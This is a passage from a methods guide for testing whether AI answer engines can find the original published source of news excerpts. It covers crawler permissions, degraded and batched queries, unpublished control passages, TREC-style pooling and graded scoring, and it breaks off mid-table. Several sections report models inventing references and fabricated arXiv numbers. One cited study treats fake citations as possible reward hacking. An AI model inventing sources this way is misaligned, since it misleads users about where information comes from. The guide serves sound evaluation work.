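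Permissions also differ between products of the same company. Google's *AI features and your website* explains that the rules for Googlebot, its ordinary search crawler, also govern the AI features in Search, while Google-Extended covers some of Google's other AI systems. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* describes another control that removes a site from the AI features in Search without changing its ordinary ranking.

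OpenAI lists separate crawlers for search, for training and for pages that a user asks ChatGPT to open. A site that blocks the search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except possibly as a navigational link. Robots.txt rules may not apply to the crawler that opens pages for users. Giving the engine an article's address is therefore an imperfect check, because the engine may open a page from a site that its search index excludes.

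The tester should record whether each answer engine can access each article. If the *Courier*'s robots.txt file has one rule for OAI-SearchBot and another for all crawlers, OAI-SearchBot should follow the rule that names it. That rule may cover only part of the site, so the tester has to check the article's own path, not just the home page. If a site returns an error such as "forbidden", the robots.txt standard treats the site as having no restrictions, but Mehri and colleagues warn that a firewall may have refused their request. They counted sites that timed out as unreachable, not blocked. The tester can likewise label each article open, closed or unknown for each engine.

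"Closed" records only the publisher's request, which AI bots may ignore. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* cites an estimate by TollBit, a company that sells crawler controls, that 30% of AI bots' page requests in late 2025 violated robots.txt. An AI company may also have licensed a closed site's content. According to Columbia Journalism Review, such deals typically give the company direct access to the content, so it doesn't need to crawl the site. Each record therefore needs a field for known licences.

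The tester also needs a column for paywalls, because a publisher can show the full text to Google's crawler and only the first paragraphs to other visitors. The baseline may then match a sentence that the answer engine cannot read. To fill in the column, the tester can open each article in a signed-out browser and note whether the excerpt is visible.

Dropping every closed article would distort a news sample, although it would be simpler. Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots* reports that 71 of 100 top British and American news sites blocked at least one crawler that fetches pages for AI answers. Mehri and colleagues found that only three of the 569 startup websites they studied blocked an AI search crawler. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler completely,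 compared with 9% of misinformation sites. A test limited to open sites would therefore over-represent less reliable publishers.

It is better to keep the closed articles and report them separately, because a blocked crawler excuses a miss but not an invented source.

Access records go out of date quickly. OpenAI estimates that its search results take about 24 hours to reflect a change in robots.txt, so the tester should read the files a day or two before the test and again on the day. The meaning of the rules can also change. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) describes a shared robots.txt instruction for refusing AI training, which Google plans to support from early 2027. At Google, the instruction will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, so a publisher that adds it only to refuse training could disappear from Gemini's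 citations while its articles still appear in the baseline Google search.

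## Adding control items: degraded, batched and missing sources

Qualified excerpts can show that an answer engine fails where plain search succeeds, but not why. Suppose two engines both miss the *Courier* article. One shortened the excerpt to "reservoir repairs" before searching, so the article never came up. The other names some newspaper regardless of what its searches return. Each gets one miss, and testing another hundred qualified excerpts would only make their miss rates more precise. Every qualified excerpt also has a source, so the tester never sees what the engines do when there is nothing to find.

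Each control item differs from the easy excerpts in one known way. A tester can make the wording vaguer, ask for several sources in one prompt, or use an unpublished passage, and then compare the scores with those on the easy excerpts.

### Degrading the query in steps

TREC's 1996 confusion track is a good model for a graded control. Kantor and Voorhees used the same 49 known-item questions to test retrieval from three copies of 55,600 documents, one clean and two scanned. About 5% of the characters were wrong in one scanned copy and about 20% in the other, which came from coarser images. Because the copies differed only in these errors, any drop in a system's score came from them.

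Voorhees and Harman's conference proceedings, *The Fifth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-5)*, explain why known-item questions suit this purpose. Scanning errors do the most harm to rare words such as names and technical terms, and people use these words to find a particular document. One question, for example, asked for theft data on the Chevrolet Corsica. Longer words are also more likely to contain errors. If each character has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a six-letter word survives intact 26% of the time and a ten-letter word 11%. At a 5% chance, the figures are 74% and 60%.

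Systems that tried to estimate the original text generally did better than those that used the damaged text as it was. On the worst copy, the weakest system found about 20 of the targets fairly early and then almost no more. Two teams got worse results when they added terms to their queries, which may matter when an answer engine rewrites an excerpt before searching.

One of the track's measures, the average rank of the targets a system found, can mislead as items get harder because it ignores misses. A system that finds only the three easiest targets, all in first place, gets a perfect average. Reciprocal rank avoids this by counting each miss as zero.

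Kantor and Voorhees damaged the documents. An excerpt tester can't alter the web and has to damage the query instead. For keyword search the effect is similar, because a match needs the same word on both sides. Random typing errors are probably too easy for a language model to repair, so changes of wording make a better test. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), which deals with search agents, lists several ways to obscure a question: blur the dates, replace names with descriptions, turn exact numbers into ranges, and delete details that give the answer away. Here they are, applied one after another to a clause from the invented *Courier* excerpt:

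| Step | Change | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Engineers will lower Harrow Moor reservoir by 11 metres in March to replace two valves from 1936 |
| 1 | Ordinary words replaced | Contractors will draw down Harrow Moor reservoir by 11 metres in March to swap two valves from 1936 |
| 2 | Dates and numbers blurred | Contractors will draw down Harrow Moor reservoir by about ten metres in spring to swap some pre-war valves |
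| 3 | Names replaced | Contractors will draw down a moorland reservoir by about ten metres in spring to swap some pre-war valves |
| 4 | Only the gist left | Something about emptying an old reservoir to fix it |

The tester runs the baseline again at every step. If plain search still finds the article at step 2 but the engine doesn't, the engine's own query or index is the likely cause. If both fail at step 3, the tester learns little about the engine. If the engine still finds the article after plain search has failed, it is doing something that plain search can't. The easy excerpts can't show this, because plain search finds all of them by design.

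Even step 1 can matter a lot. The 2026 paper *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* tested a system that looks up repair instructions. The paper reports that when questions used synonyms and different verbs, the system ranked the right block of text first only 10% of the time and in the top four 19% of the time, less than half the rate for accurately worded questions. The collection held many similar procedures, as a news archive holds many similar reports of council meetings.

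At the vaguer steps, a query may have more than one right answer. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave an AI agent 104 obscured references such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". With ordinary web search, it returned a perfect entry for 28.2%, found nothing for 30.1% and returned the wrong paper for 18.6%. When it could search a computer science bibliography directly, it found nothing for less than 2% but still returned the wrong paper for between 15% and 16%. Szeider attributes this to the queries, some of which fitted several papers. Anyone testing with excerpts should therefore have a second person read each vague version, and drop it if another article fits equally well.

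TREC's tip-of-the-tongue track is at the far end of the scale. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes 622 queries over 6.4 million Wikipedia articles. People had posted 172 of the queries on a website for half-remembered films. NIST staff wrote another 150 about films, landmarks and celebrities that they recognised in a picture but couldn't name, and language models wrote the remaining 300. One person remembered a "charlie chaplin sort of movie" in which two people in a horse costume escape on a bicycle. The answer was *Another Fine Mess*, a Laurel and Hardy film.

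The best system had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.626. The better of the two BM25 baselines had 0.111, the score it would get by ranking every right article ninth, and for more than half of the queries the right article wasn't in its first 1,000 results. If an answer engine misses an item that plain search also misses, the miss isn't evidence of a fault, although an invented answer still is. *Needle in the Web* (2025), a benchmark with adjustable vagueness, similarly found that many search agents answered fewer than 35% of its queries correctly.

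The difficulty of a vague query also depends on who writes it. On TREC's practice sets, the same BM25 baseline scored 0.065 on film queries from the website and 0.337 on the previous year's test set, which included queries written by language models. The subjects also differed, so authorship may not explain the whole gap, but Arguello and colleagues also found the website's queries harder on average than the rest. A tester who asks a language model to write the vague versions may get descriptions that are easier to search with than those real people write, and should use the baseline's score to judge how hard each step is.

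### Asking for several sources at once

Putting several unaltered items in one prompt can also make an easy task harder. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with scientific papers in *PaperAsk*. They sampled 1,000 computer science papers from the preprint server arXiv and checked by hand that Google and Bing each returned the right paper first when searching that site for its title. They then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o or GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for complete bibliographic entries for three, five or ten papers at a time. They typed all 300 queries into the products' ordinary web interfaces and checked the replies by hand.

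The failure rates rose from 2–9% at three papers to 48–98% at ten. Some of this rise is expected, because a query counted as failed if any entry was wrong or missing, and ten entries offer more chances of an error than three. If a share *f* of three-paper queries fails and errors are independent, each entry is right with probability (1 − *f*)^(1/3), and a ten-paper query fails with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^(10/3). For GPT-5, *f* is 0.09, so each entry is right 96.9% of the time, and this rule alone would produce a 27% failure rate at ten papers.

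| Failure rate | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three papers, observed | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Five papers, predicted | 3.3% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Five papers, observed | 18% | 26% | 13% |
| Ten papers, predicted | 6.5% | 27.0% | 9.7% |
| Ten papers, observed | 98% | 78% | 48% |

Except perhaps for GPT-5, the rule explains only a small part of the rise, so the individual entries did get worse as the batch grew. The predictions depend on small numbers of failures, since each batch size probably had about 100 queries. But even if GPT-4o's true failure rate at three papers were as high as 7%, which is possible, the rule would predict only about 22% at ten. The rule also assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in certain queries because some batches are harder than others, we should expect even fewer failures at ten.

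The rule does make it hard to tell how much worse. Gemini's 48% could mean that about one entry in twenty was wrong, if each failed query contained a single error, or nearly half, if every entry in those queries was wrong. The rule also hides the difference between refused or incomplete answers and invented references, which matters more for this kind of test. GPT-5 refused or gave incomplete answers in 66% of cases, which must refer to the ten-paper queries, because its total failure rate on the smaller ones was far lower. That leaves about 12% for other errors. Gemini always returned the full number of entries, but 35% of its ten-paper replies contained fabricated arXiv numbers that led to different papers. A user who fears invented references would be safer with GPT-5, even though Gemini had the lower failure rate.

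Wu and colleagues inspected the sources the products displayed and found that the products had searched far beyond arXiv, including code repositories, and picked up conflicting details. This is a plausible explanation, but they didn't test it by restricting the search. Some of the effect may be unrelated to searching. In *Judged in Company* (2026), language models that graded five items per prompt changed 9–16% of their decisions compared with grading each item alone. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) found that batching lowered accuracy on hard reasoning questions but raised it for most models on two easier sets. One small model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 28.6% on short questions, often because it stopped following the required answer format. A tester should count these formatting failures separately from wrong sources.

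Wu and colleagues report that requests for the same papers succeeded when made one at a time, but single requests can also produce errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for 931 papers, one per prompt. The models got 83.6% of the fields (such as author, year and page numbers) right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. Most of the 931 papers came from journals and conferences, where volume and page numbers add fields that a model can get wrong.

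This time the independence calculation errs in the other direction. With about eight fields per entry, independent errors would leave about 23% of entries fully correct. The observed share is more than twice that, so the errors must cluster. One reason, Rao and Callison-Burch found, is that a model sometimes replaces the whole entry with another paper's, so the author, title and venue are all wrong together.

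For news excerpts, the tester can run each excerpt alone and again in batches of three and ten, in new sessions and in random order, and grade every excerpt separately. The success rate per excerpt can then be compared directly across batch sizes, without the calculation. If an engine finds the *Courier* article alone but misses it in a batch of ten, its index and the excerpt probably didn't cause the failure. The runs with one excerpt should remain the main result, since a low score in batches of ten is weak evidence of how the engine performs for someone who asks for one source.

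*PaperAsk* also varies access to the text while keeping the batch size fixed. The researchers gave the models three claims at a time, each with the web address of a paper, and asked whether the paper supported the claim. Through the web interfaces, GPT-4o failed on 18% of these queries, GPT-5 on 12% and Gemini on 14%. When the researchers supplied the full text through the programming interface (API), the failure rates fell to 3%, 1% and 3%. The models could evidently judge the claims once they had the papers, so most of the failures came from getting or reading the text.

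This comparison changes two things at once, though, because a company's website may run a model with different settings from its API. Another task in the study suggests that the difference between website and API matters. When asked to extract items such as figure captions from papers, all three models failed more than 70% of the time through the websites. Through the API, GPT-5 succeeded 88–92% of the time, even though it still had to search for the text.

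### Passages with no published source

An abstention always counts as a miss on an easy excerpt, but it is the right answer on a passage that nobody has published, where any source the engine names is wrong. Unpublished passages show what an engine does when its searches can't succeed, which is the same situation it faces after retrieval fails on a real article.

The control passages have to look like the real ones. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike", by recombining parts of real ones. Human judges found the invented names as plausible as rare real ones but less specific. *LaunderBench* (2026) generates a new entity, value and question each time, so no model can know the answer from training.

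A tester can write news passages on the same principle, with an ordinary subject, an invented place and exact figures. One might begin: "Moving the Ellenby footbridge 40 metres upstream will add £212,000 to its cost, according to papers that councillors received on Tuesday." The passages should follow the same rules on length and quoted speech as the real excerpts. Testers should avoid changing the details of a real event, because the engine may then name a real report of it, which is arguably a sensible answer.

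Next, the tester has to check that no invented name accidentally matches something on the web. *HalluLens* (2025) ran its invented names through a search API and kept only those the search didn't find. Jung and Gonen instead discarded every name that had an exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search on a subset of the remaining names still flagged 4.6% as existing, so checking a saved collection isn't enough.

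Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used a stricter check for 300 questions with no real source. He rejected any candidate whose title matched an entry in any of four databases, allowing for small spelling differences, and then any that was too close in meaning to the top search results. In a trial, the second check caught all 30 near-duplicates. It also rejected three of six pairs of related but different papers, but this mistake is safer than missing a duplicate because the tester loses only a few usable items.

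For a news passage, the tester can search for the whole text, then the invented names, and then a paraphrase of the gist, using two search engines. Finding nothing does not prove that the passage has no source, since plain search in the running example left 35 of 250 real articles out of its first ten results. The main reason to believe the passage has no source is that the tester wrote it, and the searches only guard against a coincidental match. The passages must stay offline until the test is over. Once the tester publishes them, they have a source, so repeating the test requires new passages.

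Prompt wording strongly affects how often models invent something. Naboulsi gave 900 questions, including the 300 without a source, to open models that had no web search. Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of replies with a fabricated or misused citation from 34% to 74% among models trained to follow instructions. Across all the models, 32% of replies contained any citation when the prompt included a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, compared with 68% under a neutral prompt.

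Jung and Gonen found a similar effect. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6% of the invented terms when they asked whether the term existed, but 42% when they asked what it meant. Questions with a false premise, including those put to news chatbots, can mislead in much the same way. The Tow Center's request for a headline, publisher, date and URL also implies that an article exists. A tester should keep that prompt for all items, real and invented, and could run a second version that explicitly allows the answer "no source found".

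None of these rates applies directly to answer engines, which can search, and the evidence on whether searching helps is mixed. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often declined correctly, probably because the search found no matches. But *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared answerable questions with similar unanswerable ones and found that search raised average accuracy on the answerable ones from 55.5% to 68.8% but reduced correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The findings may differ because a search for a nonsense name returns nothing, while a search for a footbridge that goes over budget returns dozens of real footbridges. Plausible passages are therefore a harder and more realistic test than empty results.

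When an engine names a source for an unpublished passage, the tester still has to check whether the article exists. A real report about another footbridge is a misattribution, while a made-up headline with a made-up address is an invented source. The rate to report is the share of replies that contain an invented source. This rate is worth comparing with the rate on easy excerpts that the engine missed. If the engine invents sources for 5% of the unpublished passages but for 20% of the missed excerpts, a lack of search results can't fully explain why it invents them.

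An engine that declined everything would score perfectly on these items. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on nonexistent things also tended to abstain more on real ones, so the abstention rate can only be interpreted alongside the engine's results on the easy excerpts. They also checked 64 abstaining replies by hand and found that 11 included false or made-up claims about something related, so the tester should read past "I couldn't find this article" to see whether the engine goes on to suggest one.

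Fifty unpublished passages are enough to detect a frequent problem but not to rule out a rare one. If an engine invents no sources in 50 tries, its true rate of invention could still be as high as about 6%, or about 3% if it invents none in 100 tries.

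## Pooling the sources that all systems return

When the tester searched for the *Courier* excerpt, a reprint on a news portal came first and the *Courier*'s own page second. An answer engine that cites the reprint has found the right text. But if the answer key lists only the *Courier*'s URL, that engine gets the same mark as one that cites an unrelated article.

Search tests had this weakness from the start. Around 1960, the British librarian Cyril Cleverdon compared four indexing methods using 1,200 questions, each designed to retrieve one paper out of 18,000. According to *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010), a search succeeded if it retrieved that paper, so other papers that answered the question equally well did not count. For his next collection, Cleverdon wanted to identify every relevant paper, so his students checked all 1,400 papers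 against all 221 questions, making more than 300,000 comparisons. The web is too large to check this way, so testers compromise by pooling the top results of many systems and judging only those.

### How TREC builds a pool

Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed pooling in 1975, in a report on what they called an "ideal" test collection. They suggested that assessors judge only what several independent searches had found. Researchers at the time insisted on knowing every relevant document, which kept their collections small, while commercial services routinely searched hundreds of thousands of documents. The report had little effect at first, but pooling became standard after 1992, when Donna Harman and her colleagues at TREC gave research groups the documents and questions for little or no money. The groups sent back their search results, which gave TREC the independent searches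 it needed without paying for them.

TREC's classic procedure has six steps:

1. Each group runs the same questions over the same documents and submits one or more runs. A run is a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents for each question.
2. The organisers take the top 100 documents from each run they have selected, or the top 50 in some later years.
3. They merge these into one pool per question and remove duplicates.
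4. They sort the pool by document number, so that the assessor can't tell how highly any system ranked a document.
5. An assessor, usually the person who wrote the question, judges every document in the pool.
6. The scoring software treats every document outside the pool as not relevant.

In TREC's first eight years, the pools averaged 1,464 documents per question. Judging that many documents at 30 seconds each takes about 12 hours, compared with the 6,500 hours that Voorhees calculated for a full collection. This time saving depends on the assumption in step 6, which is false whenever a relevant document is missing from the pool.

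### What the pool misses

Harman checked the assumption by judging documents ranked between 101 and 200. Sanderson reports that she found 11% more relevant documents for a sample of the TREC-2 runs and 21% more for TREC-3. Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, plotted the number of relevant documents against the depth of the pool. By extending the curve, he estimated that going down to rank 500 would about double the number. TREC's figures for recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds, were therefore too high.

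Relevant documents missing from the pool don't bias a comparison if they affect every system equally. To test this, Zobel rescored each run as if it had never contributed to the pool, by removing the relevant documents that only that run had found. Soboroff and Awad report that on the TREC-5 collection, a run scored on average only 0.5% higher with its own unique finds than without them, and at most 3.5% higher. On TREC-3 the average was 2.2%. The missing documents mostly belonged to questions that already had many relevant ones, and they were spread evenly across runs, so the systems could still be ranked fairly.

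Later checks were less reassuring. Zobel removed one run at a time, but groups often submit several similar runs, so most of the documents a removed run had found could stay in the pool because the others had found them too. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, call pooling inherently biased against systems that did not contribute. In Sanderson's account, they removed whole groups from a 2006 collection and found little change in how the groups' runs ranked. When they then removed the relevant documents found only by manual runs, in which people helped with the searching, the ranking of the manual runs changed somewhat.

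Sanderson knows of only one run that would have scored badly if it had been left out of the pool. Buckley and colleagues studied it and blamed the size of the collection, which TREC built in 2005. Search systems tend to rank documents containing the words of the question's title near the top. This collection held so many such documents that they filled the pool and crowded out relevant documents with other wording, which the unusual run had found. Soboroff and Awad conclude that no fixed pool size is safe, because safety depends on the pool's depth relative to the size of the collection.

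By that standard, a pool for a broad question on the live web would be hopeless. A news excerpt is much easier because few pages contain any given sentence. Voorhees says in *Building Reusable Test Collections* that researchers know how to build collections for questions that have few right answers relative to the number of documents they can judge.

She also warns against trying to find as many right answers as possible. Some newer methods save labour by picking the next document from whichever run has recently supplied relevant ones. In one experiment, a question had 324 relevant documents, and a single run supplied a third of those the method selected, to the exclusion of other runs. The same thing can happen in an excerpt test if the tester favours one engine, looks hard for evidence that its odd citations are legitimate reprints, and marks the other engines' odd citations wrong without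 checking.

### When assessors disagree

Pooling also relies on the assessor's opinion. In one of the earliest search experiments, published in 1956, two groups judged the results separately, and one judged relevance more liberally than the other. Cleverdon saw the problems this caused and decided to centralise the judging in his own collections.

Using one assessor per question holds every system to the same standard, but that assessor's judgments may be unusual. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested how much the choice of assessor affects system rankings. Her slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, describe three independent sets of judgments for 48 TREC questions. She ranked the same systems using different combinations of these judgments and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders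 and averages 0 for random ones. NIST gives a mean tau of 0.938, which means that only about 3% of the pairs of systems swapped places. The assessors agreed with each other much less than the rankings did. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) puts their overlap at 0.36, where 1 would be full agreement.

Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on 43 questions from TREC 2019. Eight retrieval researchers rejudged the documents, with two assigned to each question. The overlap between old and new judgments was only 0.11 to 0.19 on the original four-grade relevance scale, but rose to between 0.45 and 0.48 when the grades were reduced to relevant or not relevant. The systems still ranked in nearly the same order, with a tau of 0.897. However, some systems built on large language models, or trained on their output, often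 dropped in rank under the new judgments.

There is reason to expect less stability from answer engines. An earlier study by Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton found that assessors disagreed mainly about documents low in the ranking, which have little influence on most scores. An engine that cites a single page has no low ranks, so one disputed judgment decides its whole score for that excerpt.

An excerpt test is easier to judge, because whether a page contains a given 34-word passage leaves less room for opinion. In Parry and colleagues' study, two assessors interpreted the query "is cdg airport in main paris" in nearly the same way, as a request for the distance or travel time, but still disagreed about pages that said only that the airport is near Paris. The hard cases in an excerpt test are pages that quote one sentence of the excerpt, or a later version of the article with that sentence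 rewritten. The tester should write a rule for these before judging begins, have a second person judge a sample of the pages, and report how often the two agree.

### Leaving unjudged documents out of the score

TREC's usual measures count an unjudged document as wrong. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure called bpref that ignores it instead. Bpref looks only at how often a system ranks documents that an assessor rejected above documents that an assessor accepted:

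bpref = (1/*R*) × Σ (1 − *n*/*R*)

*R* is the number of known relevant documents. The sum runs over the relevant documents that the system retrieved, so those it missed add nothing. For each retrieved relevant document, *n* is the number of rejected documents ranked above it, counting only the first *R* rejected documents in the list.

Suppose assessors have accepted three pages for an excerpt, the original and two reprints, and a search returns five pages in this order: unjudged, rejected, original, unjudged, reprint. The original and the reprint each have one rejected page above them, so each contributes 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The second reprint is missing and contributes 0. Bpref is the total divided by 3, or 0.44. Removing the two unjudged pages leaves bpref at 0.44. Average precision, TREC's most common measure, counts unjudged pages as wrong, so removing them raises it from 0.24 to 0.39.

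When an excerpt has only one known source, bpref is too coarse to be useful. The score is 1 if the source ranks above the first rejected page and 0 otherwise. For such cases, Buckley and Voorhees used a variant, bpref-10, which replaces *R* with 10 + *R* inside the sum and in the count of rejected documents. With one source, the score then moves in steps of one eleventh.

They tested bpref-10 by randomly removing judgments from three TREC collections. They treat two rankings as equivalent if tau is above 0.9. Tau between the original ranking of systems and the new one stayed above that level until half the judgments were gone in the noisiest collection, and until only a quarter were left in TREC-8. Rankings by average precision deteriorated sooner. They also deleted documents from the collections to imitate pages disappearing from the web, and none of the measures got much worse until about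 half the documents were gone. That result doesn't carry over well to excerpts, because those collections averaged 61 to 95 relevant documents per question, while an excerpt with one source and no reprints has none left if that page disappears.

Random gaps are also the easiest kind to handle. A new system may find pages that earlier systems missed because it searches differently, so the gaps in its judgments wouldn't be random. Buckley and Voorhees leave open whether bpref scores such a system fairly. *Estimating average precision with incomplete and imperfect judgments* reports that bpref moves further from the true average precision as more judgments are missing, although it still ranks systems in much the same way.

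For answer engines, bpref is best kept for the search results in an engine's log, where one query may return hundreds of pages, too many to judge. It would be a bad way to score the citations in the final answer. If assessors judge only real pages, an invented address stays unjudged, and bpref would not penalize the engine for it. TREC's rule would penalize too much, because it would mark an unlisted reprint as wrong. Engines cite few enough pages that the tester can judge them all.

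### Pooling the citations

For each excerpt, the tester pools the baseline's top three results with every address that any engine cited. If this gives about six addresses per excerpt, a test with 250 excerpts has 1,500 pages to judge, which takes 12.5 hours at 30 seconds each. Software can do much of the judging by searching each page for the excerpt, leaving the assessor to examine partial matches and pages without a match.

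Before merging, the tester has to normalise the addresses, because one page can have several. This means removing differences that don't change the page, such as "http" or "https", a final slash, or the tags that websites use to track where visitors come from. Mobile and desktop versions of an article should also count as one. Text after a question mark should be removed only if it is a tracking tag, since on some sites it contains the article's number. Many sites redirect bad addresses to the home page, and a tester who merges such an address with the home page loses the evidence that it was bad. It is safest to keep the address exactly as the engine gave it in one column and the normalised version in another.

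The tester should save a copy of every page on the day of the run, with the date and any error message. Newspapers edit and remove articles, so an assessor who opens the link three weeks later may judge a different page from the one the engine could access. The copy should come from a signed-out browser, as in the paywall check.

The assessor then sees the excerpt and the saved page, in an order unrelated to the engines. Links can reveal an engine's name even after the name column is deleted. ChatGPT, for example, often adds a tracking tag with its own name to its links, so the assessor should see only normalised addresses. The number of engines that cited a page should also be hidden, because a page that five engines cite looks more convincing than it should.

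### Six addresses for one excerpt

Here is an invented result for the *Courier* excerpt. Eight engines each cite one address, and the baseline adds its top three. That makes 11 addresses, of which eight are different as written. Engines 1, 2 and 3 all cite the *Courier* article, but engine 2's link has a tracking tag and engine 3's leads to the mobile version. After normalising, six addresses remain:

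| Address | Returned by | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The *Courier* article | Baseline (rank 2), engines 1, 2 and 3 | Original |
| Reprint on a news portal | Baseline (rank 1), engines 4 and 5 | Syndicated copy |
| Reprint on a sister newspaper's site | Engine 6 | Syndicated copy |
| Council page about another reservoir | Baseline (rank 3) | Unrelated |
| Magazine article about old valves | Engine 7 | Unrelated |
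| A *Courier* address with a plausible headline in it | Engine 8 | Does not exist |

If the tester compares each citation letter by letter with one listed address, only engine 1 is right. Normalising the addresses first raises the number to three. After the assessor judges the pooled sources, six of the eight engines are found to have led the reader to the text, including engine 6, which cited a reprint the tester didn't know about. The engines' answers are the same throughout, but the reported failure rate on this excerpt falls from seven in eight to two in eight.

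A copy may still deserve less credit than the original, since the prompt asked for the original publisher, but at this stage the assessor only records which kind of page it is. If copies count for the engines, they must also count for the baseline. Here, counting them moves the baseline's first correct page from rank 2 to rank 1. For an article that ranked seventh behind six reprints, counting the reprints changes the baseline's result from a miss to a hit, so ignoring them would make plain search look worse than it is.

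The pool can also expose a mistake in the answer key. If the portal's copy has an earlier date and credits a news agency, the *Courier* article may itself be a reprint. The tester should then correct the key for every engine.

Accepting any address that several systems return would be quicker than judging the sources, but less reliable. Sanderson describes a similar experiment on TREC data, in which Ian Soboroff and colleagues picked commonly retrieved documents from the pool at random and treated them as relevant. The resulting ranking of systems matched the official one fairly well overall, but it placed the best systems in the middle or near the bottom because they had found relevant documents that few others had. In the example, requiring two systems to agree would reject engine 6's good reprint. It could also approve a wrong article if two engines used the same search index and made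 the same mistake.

Engine 8's address doesn't fit the usual scheme. TREC systems choose from a supplied set of documents, even in the 2025 track on generated answers with citations, so an assessor always has something to read. Engine 8's address leads to no page, so the assessor can't judge its relevance. Labelling the address "unrelated" would give engines 7 and 8 the same result. But engine 7's reader reaches a real article and can see that it is about something else, while engine 8's reader gets an error page and may assume that the *Courier* has moved the story. Such addresses need a separate class, labelled only "no page found" at first, because the tester still has to check whether a page once existed there.

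### Adding an engine later

Suppose a ninth engine comes out six months after the test and cites a third reprint, on a local radio station's site. The pool doesn't contain that address, so a tester who reuses the old judgments as a complete answer key will mark the citation wrong. To avoid this, the assessor has to judge every new address the engine cites. The first eight engines keep their scores, because each score depends only on an engine's own citations, and the assessor has already judged all of those. In this respect an excerpt test is easier to extend than a TREC collection, where a newly found relevant document lowers the recall of every system that missed it.

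People who reuse published judgments often won't do this extra work, so it helps to tell them how much skipping it affects scores. Zobel's test estimates this. The tester removes the copies that only one engine cited, rescores that engine, and repeats this for each engine. In the example, engine 6 would lose its credit and the others would keep theirs. If engines lost an average of four percentage points over all the excerpts, a newcomer's score from the old list would probably be about four points too low.

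If the tester has since published the excerpts, the new engine may also cite the test's own data file, so the written rules should exclude that file.

The new batch should also include some pages from the first round. Soboroff and Awad note that even the same assessor judges differently at different times, and judging the old pages again shows whether the standard has shifted. Including old pages also keeps the judging blind, because an assessor who saw only new addresses would know that every page came from the ninth engine.

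## Grading sources that are partly right

For the invented *Courier* excerpt, the assessor sorted six pooled addresses into an original, two copies, two unrelated pages and an address that leads nowhere. To compare engines over many excerpts, the tester also has to decide how much each kind of page is worth. Four grades are enough:

| Grade | Page | In the *Courier* pool |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The original publisher's page for the article | The *Courier* article |
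| 2 | An authorised copy of the article | The portal's and the sister newspaper's reprints |
| 1 | A page that quotes the passage and names its origin | None |
| 0 | Anything else | The council page and the magazine article |

The Tow Center labeled each answer by how many of its details were right. The grades in this section apply only to the cited page, so the tester still needs separate columns for the headline, publisher and date.

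### Where to draw the lines

An original gets a higher grade than a copy because a reader sent to a portal's reprint finds the right text but may credit the portal or record the reprint's date. A copy is just as good for someone who only wants to read the article, so the tester should also report the share of answers graded 2 or 3. If the text came from a news agency that has no public page for it, the tester should drop the excerpt because there is no original to find.

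An authorised copy has the whole article, while a page that quotes it usually has only a fragment, perhaps out of context. Permission is harder to check than completeness, but a credit line or a shared owner is often enough to confirm it. A site that copies the full article without permission and names the *Courier* gets a 1. Its text may match the portal's word for word, but a 2 would rate a content scraper as highly as a licensed partner. If the tester can't tell whether a copy is authorised, the cautious choice is to give it a 1 and note how many pages this affected.

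A page that quotes the passage without naming its origin gets 0, because the task was to find the source and the reader can't trace the passage to the *Courier* from that page. This is the most debatable grading rule, since the page does contain the excerpt.

The *Courier*'s homepage also gets 0. It rarely contains the passage, and its contents change through the day, so the reader would have to search for the article again. The engine still gets credit in the publisher column for citing the right newspaper.

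An updated version of the article gets a 3. Suppose the reservoir work slips from March to April and the *Courier* edits the sentence at the same address. The engine can't cite the old wording, because that version no longer has its own address. The tester's saved copy from the baseline search shows that the page once contained the excerpt. A follow-up article that repeats the sentence counts as a separate article, because it has its own headline, date and address. It gets a 1 because it quotes the passage and appears on the site of the newspaper that first printed it.

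### From grades to nDCG

The usual measure for a ranked list of graded pages is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. It starts from discounted cumulative gain, which adds up the value of the pages and counts lower ranks for less:

DCG = Σ (2^grade − 1) / log₂(rank + 1)

Grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0, so an original is worth more than two copies. Some researchers use the grade itself as the gain, which makes an original worth only one and a half copies. Here is the calculation for the baseline search on the *Courier* excerpt, which returned a copy, the original and an unrelated page:

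| Rank | Page | Grade | Gain | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
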